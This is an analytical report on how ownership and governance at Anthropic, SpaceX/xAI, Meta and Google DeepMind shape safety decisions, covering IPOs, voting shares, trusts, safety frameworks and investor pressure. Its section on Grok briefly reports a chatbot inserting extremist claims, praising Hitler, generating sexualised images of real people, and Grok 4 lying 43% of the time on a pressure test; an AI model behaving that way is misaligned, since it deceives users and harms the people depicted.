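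By July 2025 Anthropic was willing to seek money from Gulf states directly. In a message to staff published by Wired, Amodei admitted that this would probably enrich dictators. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He argued that the region had $100 billion or more to invest and that Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without that money. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a funding round that September, and MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, helped lead another in February 2026.

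Amodei wanted the Gulf investors to have purely financial stakes. He acknowledged that they could gain some influence anyway, because a company that hopes for their money in the next round may hesitate to offend them. This is the best argument for refusing a non-voting investor, and it is strongest when the company has few other sources of money. Anthropic has raised nearly $120 billion from many investors, so it could probably offend any one of them and still raise the money it needs. No public report suggests that a Gulf investor has asked it to weaken a precaution.

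Refusing money from Gulf funds would not necessarily make AI safer, because the funds could invest in a competitor instead, and public shareholders can now sell to them. There could still be other good reasons to refuse, such as what a government might do with its profits. Anthropic's change of mind shows how the need for capital can weaken a principle. Its reason for accepting the money, that a developer without it would fall behind, could justify taking money from almost any investor.

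Amazon and Google have more leverage than the Gulf funds because Anthropic also depends on them for computing power. Zinner puts Amazon's holding after the IPO at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%. All of these shares are non-voting, but the two companies' contracts with Anthropic give them other rights. Google had agreed to provide up to $20 billion more if certain conditions were met. It paid $10 billion at the IPO, and the rest remained conditional. The chip company AMD had promised up to $5 billion, to be paid as Anthropic received and installed the chips, but paid half early. Another supplier, Broadcom, bought about $1 billion of shares and has also offered to lend Anthropic money to rent its equipment.

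The IPO turned $12.5 billion of conditional promises into cash, which reduced the suppliers' leverage. Anthropic now has less reason to worry that a delayed model will mean losing the next payment. But it has about $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and $70.7 billion of that falls due within a year of 30 September 2026. Zinner adds that the suppliers' contractual rights do not prove that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

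Amazon also owns part of OpenAI, which could make it less keen on a race between the two developers. However, it sells computing power to both, and a race increases how much they buy. Those sales could easily matter more to Amazon than a slower pace.

### When caution cost money

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come when public benefit "becomes costly", according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Anthropic had faced several such tests before it went public, with mixed results.

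#### The dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude, the company's AI model, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Claude. The department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that can also stop military contractors from using a company's products. Anthropic sued and told the court that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue that year.

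Reuters reported in March that some investors were pushing Anthropic to calm the dispute, and that Amodei had discussed it with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Anthropic kept both restrictions. The dispute was still unresolved in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), which also suggested that some investors might pay less for shares in a public benefit corporation.

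This is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept a large risk of losing money for a principle. It is weaker evidence about whether they would take safety shortcuts, because the dispute was about how a customer could use a model, not how carefully Anthropic tested it. The refusal also brought some benefits. Claude's app rose to the top of Apple's US download chart, and many AI researchers prefer an employer that sets such limits.

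The founders' special share cannot explain the refusal, because the share did not yet exist. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes. Investors who disliked the refusal could not easily have overturned it, since they chose only one director on their own.

#### The Responsible Scaling Policy

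In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told Time that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on. In the new policy, Anthropic promised regular reports on risk and some outside review. The policy also allowed for a delay if Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and believed the danger of a catastrophe was significant.

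*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a blog post about who could make a publicly traded Anthropic stop, compares the old policy to a mast that the company untied itself from. A promise is most useful when it becomes hard to keep, and Anthropic gave this one up because of the situation it was meant for. Whether that was a safety shortcut depends on whether Kaplan was right about competitors. But every developer can make the same argument, and none will pause if they all make it.

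There is no sign that investors asked for the change. Anthropic had raised $30 billion less than two weeks earlier, so it did not urgently need to please them. An earlier change is harder to defend. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for the model so that it no longer covered some employees who might steal it. The original standard may have been unrealistic, but lowering it just before it applied gave outsiders good reason to suspect a shortcut.

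#### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public because it was so good at hacking. It gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the research group Epoch AI, confirmed a jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

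Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales as a precaution that no law required, at a time when customers were eager for better models. This may have cost less than it appears to, because the announcement was powerful advertising and Anthropic had limited computing power to serve more customers. Anthropic still raised $65 billion from investors at a valuation of $965 billion on 28 May, while the restriction was in force.

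Several suppliers, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, were among the first companies to get access to Mythos Preview. They were sensible choices, since much of the world's software runs on their products. But their early access also shows how a strategic investor can benefit from a precaution that shuts out ordinary customers.

#### Slowing down alone

Anthropic's prospectus contains no promise to slow down if competitors don't. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators inside the company, but would carry out the rest of "Pacing the Frontier", a plan for slower AI development, only if the whole industry took part. Anthropic also told investors that it planned to use AI to build better AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

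A prospectus is an imperfect guide to a company's ideals, since the company can be sued over what it tells investors. Anthropic's prospectus still warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Lichtenberg notes. It is consistent with the February scaling policy on slowing down. Anthropic has unilaterally restricted a model for two months but has not promised to stop for longer while others continue.

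### The mission and the founders

The legal scholar Gad Weiss calls such designs "aligned structuring". *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* uses the term for any division of votes and profits that aims to put the public interest ahead of profit when a start-up decides how to develop AI. The idea is to give control to people who gain nothing from a risky release.

Anthropic's outside lawyers defended the trust along these lines in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). They described it as an experiment by founders who believed AI might soon become immensely powerful. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* adds that the founders did not think public benefit status was enough alone. The trust is meant to select directors who will use the freedom that status gives them to be careful.

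The structure would help most if someone tried to buy Anthropic. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told ABC News that Twitter's directors had little choice but to accept Elon Musk's bid, because he offered far more than their advisers thought the company was worth. Anthropic's directors could refuse such an offer if they thought the buyer would be reckless. This would protect Anthropic against amoral drift, in which a bidder who cares only about money takes over a company and abandons its precautions.

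Weiss himself is sceptical of aligned structuring. Investors, suppliers and founders can control the money, computers or knowledge that a company needs, so even a perfectly unselfish director may give way to them rather than let the company fail. Unselfish directors may also make worse decisions. Some dangerous releases happen because managers put profit first, but others happen because nobody recognised the danger, and an outside director with less information is less likely to recognise it than the engineers are.

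Weiss also doubts that most start-ups could adopt such a structure, since it may scare off investors and staff. Anthropic's IPO shows that a very successful company can. Investors paid $83 a share even though the prospectus warned that their votes would generally not affect any outcome. Investors often accept this from technology companies. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. A small start-up with unproven products would have less bargaining power.

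Other critics think the design mainly protects the founders. The trust already had the right to elect a majority of the board before the IPO, so the founders did not need 50.1% of the votes to stop shareholders from taking control. The special share adds control over the other three seats and over shareholder proposals, which lets the founders stay on the board even if both the trust and the public want them to leave. That is valuable if they are the people most committed to safety, but it would be dangerous if they became overconfident or started to believe that only Anthropic should win.

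Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, and the trustees have since chosen their own successors. Founders who care about safety would probably pick people who share that concern, but they might also pick people who trust them too much. Mowshowitz regards the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. An experienced economist or diplomat can tell when an executive is being evasive, but may not know what to ask about a test result.

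Nobody outside Anthropic can easily tell whether the trustees are doing their job. Profit appears in the accounts every quarter, but ABC News reports that the company has wide freedom in how it measures its benefit to society. Kreps noted that people in Silicon Valley may sincerely believe that what they are building is good for humanity. Anthropic could make the trust easier to judge by publishing how often the trustees have questioned a release, what happened next and what any delay cost. Until then, the lack of any known conflict between the trustees and the executives could mean either that the executives are careful or that the trustees have not challenged them.

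### Founder control and the coal mines

Safety violations rose at coal mines after their owners listed on the stock market, apparently because scattered shareholders watched managers less closely and paid them for output instead. The founders' 50.1% of the votes seems to prevent this at Anthropic, because public shareholders cannot elect directors who would introduce bonuses for faster releases and cannot dismiss an executive who refuses to hurry.

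But a coal company's main shareholder protected miners by supervising the managers, while several of Anthropic's founders are the managers, and their votes shield them from supervision. The trust has to supervise them instead, and its powers did not change much when the company listed. Founder control therefore blocks one way a listing could make Anthropic less careful, but the company's safety still depends on how well the trust supervises the founders.

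The share price could put pressure on Anthropic even without shareholder votes. Many employees own shares, and they can now see each day how a delay or failed launch affects their savings. Anthropic will also need to raise more money for its computing contracts, and a lower share price would make that more expensive. To raise $50 billion at $83 a share, it would have to issue about 600 million shares, and twice as many if the price halved.

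The IPO has relieved this pressure for now. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic had about $131 billion even before it went public, so it could pay for a delay of several months without asking investors for anything. The pressure should return as its commitments fall due. The founders' control is also temporary. They can choose to give it up ten years after the IPO, and once their control ends, public shareholders will elect the directors not chosen by the trust. The board will then have three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, so new shareholders would need several years to replace all the directors they are entitled to elect.

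## SpaceX and Meta, developers controlled by one founder

Elon Musk at SpaceX and Mark Zuckerberg at Meta can vote their special shares without anyone else's agreement, whereas the special share held by Anthropic's seven founders counts only if a majority of them agree. Musk's and Zuckerberg's special shares carry ten votes each, compared with one for the public's shares. Each man is both chief executive and chairman of the board he elects.

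SpaceX became a frontier AI developer by buying xAI, Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok chatbot. xAI had taken over the social network X in March 2025. SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and listed on the stock market that June.

### Votes, profits and the power to dismiss

investingLive's *SpaceX files for Nasdaq IPO with Musk retaining 85.1% voting control* (2026) reported that Musk had 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before the IPO. SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, a later version of the prospectus, put his share after the IPO at 82.3% if the banks bought all the extra shares on offer, which they did. Selling about $75 billion of shares to the public therefore reduced his share of the vote by less than three percentage points.

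His claim on profits is much smaller. He owned roughly 42% of the company before the IPO, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX's public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026), and the new shares would have reduced that to about 40%. The gap is wider at Meta, where Zuckerberg had about 61% of the votes and just under 14% of the shares in spring 2025, according to figures in its proxy statement. The last row of the table applies the $5 billion delay from the Anthropic example to both founders.

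| | Musk at SpaceX | Zuckerberg at Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 82.3% | About 61% |
| Share of profits | About 40% | About 14% |
| Personal loss if a delay costs the company $5 billion | About $2 billion | About $700 million |

Each of Anthropic's founders would lose about $70 million. Musk controls SpaceX and also has a very large financial interest in speed, so special voting shares don't always separate control from profit.

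A second rule protects Musk's control even if new shares dilute his votes below half. The holders of SpaceX's special shares elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, so they would choose five on a board of nine. Only they can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, and he owns most of the special shares. The rule has no end date. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter from an association of large investors, asked SpaceX to give every share one vote, or at least to phase out the special votes within seven years.

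### Limits on lawsuits at SpaceX

Shareholders who cannot outvote a founder can usually still sue. SpaceX is a Texas company, and its bylaws use recent Texas laws to make that difficult. Shareholders who believe that the directors ignored warnings about a dangerous model can sue on the company's behalf only if they together own at least 3% of SpaceX, a stake worth about $53 billion at the IPO price. They must also prove fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of the law, not just carelessness.

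Shareholders could instead argue that SpaceX misled them about the danger. They need no minimum stake for this, but each must sue alone. Mohsen Manesh, a law professor, explains how this works in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026). The bylaws first send every dispute to a Texas business court. Federal law bars state courts from hearing the most important fraud claims, so the bylaws then move those claims to private arbitration, where federal law protects bans on class actions. An investor who has lost $2,000 is unlikely to pay a lawyer to bring an individual case.

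Courts may still reject parts of this design. Claims about the IPO documents stay in the Texas court, and Manesh considers the ban on class actions weakest for those claims. But a federal judge has upheld a similar ownership threshold at another Texas company.

Even to propose a vote at SpaceX's annual meeting, shareholders generally must have held 3% of the voting shares for six months and must campaign to holders of two thirds of the votes. CalPERS, the California pension fund whose forced sale of coal shares preceded a rise in safety violations, objected to the company's rules in a joint letter with New York's state and city comptrollers, The Texas Lawbook reported.

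These bylaws cover only disputes with shareholders, so they don't change what SpaceX may have to pay for harming outsiders. A woman whose photograph Grok has turned into a sexual image can still sue, and regulators can still impose fines. But the bylaws remove most of the pressure that shareholders could add.

### The power to be cautious or careless

A founder with secure control can pay for precautions even if they lower the share price. The directors of an ordinary company might worry that a delay costing $5 billion would attract activist investors or a takeover bid, but Musk and Zuckerberg could wait for the price to recover. The law professor Alessio Pacces argues similarly in Board Agenda's *Can dual class shares help to curb greenhouse gases* (2023) that founders with extra votes can invest in risky low-carbon technology, especially if large funds support them.

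Zuckerberg has shown that he can defy investors. In October 2022 Brad Gerstner, whose fund owned Meta shares, publicly urged him to limit spending on virtual reality to $5 billion a year. Meta's virtual reality division lost $13.7 billion that year and $16.1 billion the next. Zuckerberg used his freedom to pursue an ambition, but he could also have used it to fund safety tests.

The same freedom protects a careless founder. A safety committee can halt a release at OpenAI, and a trust can replace most of Anthropic's directors. At SpaceX, Musk can replace any director who asks for a delay. Sulaeman (2026) objects in *SpaceX's investors are giving up control to buy into Musk's vision* that the company shifts environmental costs onto the public while its share structure prevents investors from intervening. One example is xAI's use of fossil fuels to power its data centres. In 2025 environmental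 lawyers counted up to 35 gas turbines at its site in Memphis, Tennessee, before the county had issued an air permit for any of them.

Founder control doesn't remove every outside pressure. SpaceX owed $29 billion at the end of March 2026, and US government agencies provided about a fifth of its revenue in 2025. Lenders and the government could therefore demand more care, as could engineers whom the company would struggle to replace, though none of them has a duty to do so.

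In the shortcut condition, special voting shares give the founder control, so the decision depends on how much he cares about outsiders (*a*) and how dangerous he thinks the model is (*d*). Character predicts misconduct only weakly, so investors and the public can't be confident in advance which kind of founder they have.

### What research finds about founder control

Most research on special voting shares is about whether they are good for investors. Adams (2026), in *The Governance of Dual Class Firms*, calls the evidence on their value inconclusive and finds no sign that chief executives stay longer at companies that have them. *The Dynamic Trade Off of Dual Class Shares* (2026), which covers half a century of US companies, finds that a company's value rises after it adopts such shares and later declines, while its innovation remains higher. These results don't show how such companies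 treat outsiders.

Pollution is a better test. In *Controlled Firms, Preferences, and Carbon Emissions*, Dyck, Lins and colleagues (2025) compared the 2023 emissions of 3,319 listed companies outside the United States. To estimate how much each controlling family cared about the environment, they had two AI models search public information for signs such as donations and support for environmental policies. The models had to ignore how clean the family's company was.

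Companies whose controlling families cared little emitted about 20% more carbon than companies without a controlling owner. When the families cared a lot, emissions were no different from those of companies without a controlling owner. Control thus allowed indifferent owners to pollute more, but did not on average reduce emissions under concerned owners.

Cost seems to be one reason. Family companies emitted 20% to 40% more where further cuts in emissions were likely to be expensive, whatever the family believed. Where cuts were cheap, companies whose families cared had 35% lower direct emissions, but this didn't hold when the study also counted emissions from purchased energy. This is a bad sign for AI because delaying a frontier model is expensive.

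An earlier paper by the same team, *Family-Controlled Firms and Environmental Sustainability* (Dyck, Lins and colleagues, 2024), used 2022 data and found that family companies polluted no more than others, and emitted about 20% less in countries with weak climate policies. The two papers' findings may conflict because more companies reported their emissions in 2023. If the most polluting family companies had not reported before then, the earlier comparison would have made family companies look cleaner than they were. Each paper compares companies in a single year, so neither can show that family control caused any difference in emissions.

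Two studies look directly at special voting shares. *Is Insider Control Good for Environmental Performance?* (2018) found worse environmental performance at companies that have them. The difference came from companies where insiders had many more votes than their ownership alone would give them, while small increases in insiders' voting control went with better performance. *Excess insider control and corporate social responsibility* (Forst, Chavez and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern, mainly in how companies treated employees and communities. Judged by the gap between votes and ownership, Zuckerberg's position is more worrying than Musk's, because his share of the votes is more than four times his share of the profits, while Musk's is about twice.

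However, ratings of social responsibility can mislead. Dyck and colleagues (2024) found that family companies scored badly on published policies and targets even though their emissions were no worse. They estimated that rating agencies give emissions a weight of only 2% to 10% in environmental scores. A founder who doesn't need to impress investors may publish fewer policies without being less careful.

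None of these studies counts accidents, and the closest evidence is about company boards. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (2024) links independent directors to safer workplaces, partly because they tie the chief executive's pay to safety. But the benefit depends on who owns the company, because shareholders elect the directors. At SpaceX, Musk would decide who was elected even if most directors were independent, and the company plans to use stock exchange exemptions that let companies with a controlling shareholder go without an independent majority.

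### Grok's failures

Musk has long warned about dangerous AI. In August 2024 he supported a California bill that would have required safety tests for the largest models, even though it would have applied to xAI. By then xAI had quietly given up its status as a public benefit corporation, according to CNBC. Despite his stated concern about catastrophe, his own company has had several smaller failures.

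#### Extremist answers

In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions that had bypassed its review process. It then published the instructions and promised round-the-clock monitoring. Musk had made similar claims about South Africa, but his involvement in the change is only presumed.

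In July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and explained that, for 16 hours, the chatbot had followed instructions that included not being afraid to offend politically correct people. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please its users. His wish for a less restrained chatbot is well documented. He had complained publicly about Grok's answers and promised to change them. It is not known whether he approved those instructions. A Turkish court ordered a block on some of Grok's posts.

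#### A late safety framework

The next day xAI launched a more capable model, Grok 4, without a safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission. xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities. But outsiders could not check the results until xAI published them on 20 August, six weeks after the launch.

xAI's safety framework was also late. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the company had agreed to publish one by February 2025. By that deadline it had published only a draft, which applied to unspecified future models, and it promised a revised version within three months. The final version came out more than three months after the promised date, on the same day as the Grok 4 report. Musk could have prevented the delay as chief executive, but his role in it is presumed, because no published document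 shows that he chose it.

The final framework sets numerical limits, which makes it easier to check than many others. A model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, such as requests for help with biological weapons. It must also lie less than half the time on a test of whether models lie under pressure. Grok 4 lied 43% of the time, so it passed. A limit that permits so much lying can hardly restrain a developer, but xAI published a number that critics could challenge. In July 2025 it also agreed to sign the safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary code for AI developers, but rejected the rest.

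#### Sexual images

The flood of sexualised images in early 2026 looks more like a safety shortcut than an honest mistake, because xAI had been warned. In August 2025 it released a "Spicy" mode for making images and videos, and a journalist at The Verge soon got a topless video of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity. The looser modes were deliberate, since the prospectus describes them as designed to produce "less reserved or irreverent outputs", according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*.

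Musk's role is better documented here than in the earlier failures, though the evidence comes from an anonymous source. CNN reported in January 2026 that he had long been unhappy about restrictions on Grok, and had complained about limits on its image tool at a meeting shortly before the scandal. Three members of xAI's small safety team left around the same time. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made, and warned that people who used it to create illegal material would face consequences.

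Governments acted faster than any shareholder could have. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within two days of each other in January. Britain, California and the European Union opened investigations the same month. xAI first limited image-making on X to paying users, then said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. The Jerusalem Post reported that these limits slowed the abuse but did not end it, and that Musk ignored a summons from French prosecutors in April.

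According to Satter, Wang and Dastin, SpaceX acknowledged in its prospectus that it had already lost access to some markets because of such inquiries. The company set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, according to OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026). That is about 0.03% of the company's value at the IPO, so a temporary ban in a large market probably worried Musk more.

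xAI was still a private company when these failures began, so pressure from public shareholders cannot explain them. Competition may explain the hurried launch of Grok 4, but it is a poor explanation for the Spicy mode, since the other leading developers did not offer one like it.

### Meta's chatbots and its open models

In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from Meta's internal rules for its chatbots. The document, more than 200 pages long, allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the examples mistaken and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

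This was a shortcut, because a ban would have taken little effort and several teams had read the rule. There is no evidence that Zuckerberg approved the document itself, but his influence on the wider policy is better documented. In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general had filed in a lawsuit against Meta. According to these messages, in early 2024 Zuckerberg wanted looser rules for AI companions than his staff had proposed, and he had rejected parental controls. But he also thought, according to the messages, that the companions should not have explicit conversations with younger teenagers. Meta accused the state of selecting documents to mislead. The messages are staff members' accounts of his views, so they are good but not conclusive evidence.

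Meta tightened its rules after they became public. In August 2025 it began training its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers or discuss suicide or self-harm with them. It announced parental controls in October, and the following January it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready. A group of 44 state attorneys general had warned AI companies about harm to children, and the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from Meta and six other companies. As with Grok, public exposure and government pressure seem to have led to the changes, rather than the founder's control.

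#### Releasing model weights

Zuckerberg's role is clearest in Meta's decision to release model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. Anyone who downloads them can run the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on, so the developer cannot withdraw a dangerous release. In July 2024 Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1, its largest model at the time, and Zuckerberg defended the decision in a signed letter. He argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them. He also said that releasing the weights suited Meta's business, because Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's technology and did not make its money by selling access to models.

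Before releasing Llama 3.1, Meta tested whether it gave people significant help with cyberattacks or with planning chemical and biological attacks, and found that it did not. Meta also published tools for filtering harmful requests, though a malicious user can leave them out. Open release may well have been reasonable for a model of that ability, but the decision depended heavily on one person's estimate of *d*.

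A year later, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", because much more capable AI would bring new safety risks. He could have been using his control as founder to be cautious. He could also have been making a commercial decision, since Meta was by then spending far more on AI and had more to gain from keeping its best models to itself.

#### The Frontier AI Framework

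Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, by the deadline that xAI met only with a draft. The policy covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. If a model could uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta could not reduce the danger, Meta would stop developing it. If a model would only make a catastrophe significantly easier, Meta would not release it until it had reduced the risk.

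Meta's rule to stop covers only what a model would "uniquely" enable, so it may not apply if a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model. The framework also leaves out the danger that a model might escape human control. Senior managers make the final judgement, and Zuckerberg's part in writing the policy is only presumed. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign any part of the European Union's code, arguing that the code went beyond the law and created legal uncertainty. Meta's global affairs chief announced the refusal, so Zuckerberg's approval is again presumed. Zuckerberg could strengthen or abandon the framework at any time, and no shareholder could outvote him.

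## Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, developers funded by a parent company

Musk and Zuckerberg can outvote their outside shareholders, while Google DeepMind and DeepSeek went for years without having to raise money from outside investors. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has paid for DeepMind since 2014, mostly from advertising profits, and a Chinese hedge fund paid for DeepSeek until June 2026. If impatient investors were the main cause of safety shortcuts, we would expect these two developers to have been unusually careful.

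### The promises Google made when it bought DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, then a small London company, in January 2014. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* gives the price as $600 million, while Sifted gives it as $400 million. Co-founder Demis Hassabis had spent much of 2013 negotiating terms, hoping to get Google's money and computers without giving up control.

Hodson reports that Google and DeepMind signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. It gave an Ethics Board control of any AGI DeepMind might create, and all three founders reportedly sat on that board. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing. But it covered a technology that did not exist yet, so the board had no clear say over ordinary products. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a critical commentary from July 2026, quotes DeepMind researcher Andreas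 Kirsch as saying that the board held one informal meeting in 2015 and then effectively lapsed.

DeepMind also had informal power. Many of its researchers felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, and its scientific successes brought Google good publicity. However, it depended on Alphabet's money. In 2017 it spent £200 million on staff and lost £282 million. In 2018 Google set up its own health division and took over the DeepMind team that made an app for British hospitals. DeepMind then disbanded the independent panel that had reviewed the team's work.

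DeepMind's managers also sought legal independence. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) describes their proposals, which included a partial spin-off and a legal structure used by nonprofits. Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021 and left the review of DeepMind's work to an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives. The founders had already sold their control rights, so they had little to bargain with except the threat of leaving. Hassabis decided to rely on building trust with Google instead, and Kirsch quotes him as saying, "Safety isn't about governance structures."

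### Who decides on a release

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its own AI laboratory, because competitors were investing heavily in AI. The merged unit, Google DeepMind, builds the Gemini models that Google puts into its products. After an embarrassing failure of Gemini's image generator in 2024, Hassabis demanded and got more control over the work, according to Constantin's *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (2026).

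He gave up that control in August 2026, when he became the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs Google DeepMind from California and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu oversees frontier research, model development and the Gemini app, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*. He is therefore responsible for both the research and a product that needs new models.

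Google's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities, also requires an internal governance body to find the safeguards adequate before Google makes a model with such abilities generally available. Google's own managers staff these bodies, and no outsider can halt a release, as OpenAI's safety committee can. If Pichai and Kavukcuoglu wanted to launch a model despite objections, only Alphabet's board could overrule them. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of Alphabet's votes, so they can choose that board.

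### What a rich parent changes

Alphabet made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, so it could pay for an accident that would bankrupt a start-up. In the earlier example, a company with $2 billion faced an expected bill of $20 million for skipping the tests. Alphabet could pay its full share of the damage, so its expected bill would be $50 million. That is still less than the $100 million the tests cost, so wealth alone would not give Alphabet a financial reason to run them.

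Alphabet also has other products to protect. Google had a capable chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 but did not open it to the public. In December 2022 its executives told staff that Google had to be more careful than a start-up because it had a bigger reputation to lose.

By then OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, which could answer many of the questions people typed into Google. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, within ten weeks. An advertisement for Bard contained a factual error, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google still kept going because it had a search business to defend. Search advertising brought in nearly $200 billion in 2024, so losing 1% of it to a competitor would cost about $2 billion a year. In the shortcut condition, this potential loss raises *c*, the money saved by dropping a precaution, far above what a start-up with no existing business would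 save.

The same people controlled Alphabet before and after ChatGPT appeared, so competition explains Google's change of pace better than ownership does. Ownership did, however, affect how much Google stood to lose by waiting.

Some senior staff have found the parent company's interests limiting. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 to found a public benefit corporation called Discovery Loop. He said that working outside a public company let his team make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Discovery Loop is not fully independent of Google, though, since Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply its computing power.

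### The Gemini 2.5 Pro report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report and published a short one about three weeks later. Fortune reported that an AI governance expert called the report "meager" and "worrisome". Google said that the first release was experimental and that it had already tested the model, but the public could use the model before the report came out.

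In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of what Fortune called a "breach of trust" over the delay. They argued that Google had broken the commitments it made at the 2024 Seoul summit to be open about its safety tests. No outside investor had asked Google to hurry. The late report looks like a safety shortcut, though a fairly mild one if Google had finished the important tests before the release. Google was quicker with its next flagship model, Gemini 3 Pro, and published a report on the model's dangerous abilities at about the time of its launch in November 2025.

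### Google's safety decisions in 2026

In 2026 Google agreed to let the US Defense Department use its models for any lawful purpose, terms Anthropic had refused. Google's AI principles ruled out weapons and surveillance from 2018 until 2025, when the company dropped the exclusions in a statement that Hassabis co-wrote. More than 600 employees signed a letter against the contract. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, organised a separate petition with over 250 signatures and proposed a body to review military uses. Turner says Hassabis referred the proposal to two policy staff, who let it lapse. Turner then resigned.

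Like Anthropic's refusal, the contract had nothing to do with testing, but it is still useful evidence about the effect of having a rich parent. Anthropic expected to lose billions of dollars by refusing. Alphabet could have absorbed such a loss easily, but that was not enough to make Google keep its principle. A government also has more ways to put pressure on a developer with a large parent. The Justice Department had sued Google over its power in both search and advertising, though there is no evidence that this influenced the contract.

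In July 2026 Hassabis called for an American standards body that would test frontier models and could coordinate a slowdown. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Critics objected that the plan might not cover models that companies use only internally. The proposal suggests that Hassabis thinks even a company as rich as Google needs its competitors to slow down too. Google DeepMind also published a three-page statement on preventing biological misuse, but gave few details of its methods, partly because they could help an attacker.

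Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind its planned June launch when Hassabis stepped back, but Nolan describes the delay as one of Google's difficulties, not as a precaution.

### Owning part of a competitor

Google's 13.4% stake in Anthropic was worth about $147 billion at the IPO price (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). The stake carries no votes, so Google cannot use it to slow Anthropic down. But the stake might give Google less reason to hurry, because Google gets back part of any profit it loses to Anthropic.

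Google's stake in Anthropic only slightly reduces what Google would lose by delaying Gemini. If a delay cost Google $400 million, and $300 million of that went to Anthropic, Google would recover about $40 million through its stake and still lose $360 million. If half of the $300 million went to OpenAI instead, Google would recover only $20 million. Anthropic owns no part of Google, so it has no matching reason to delay its own models.

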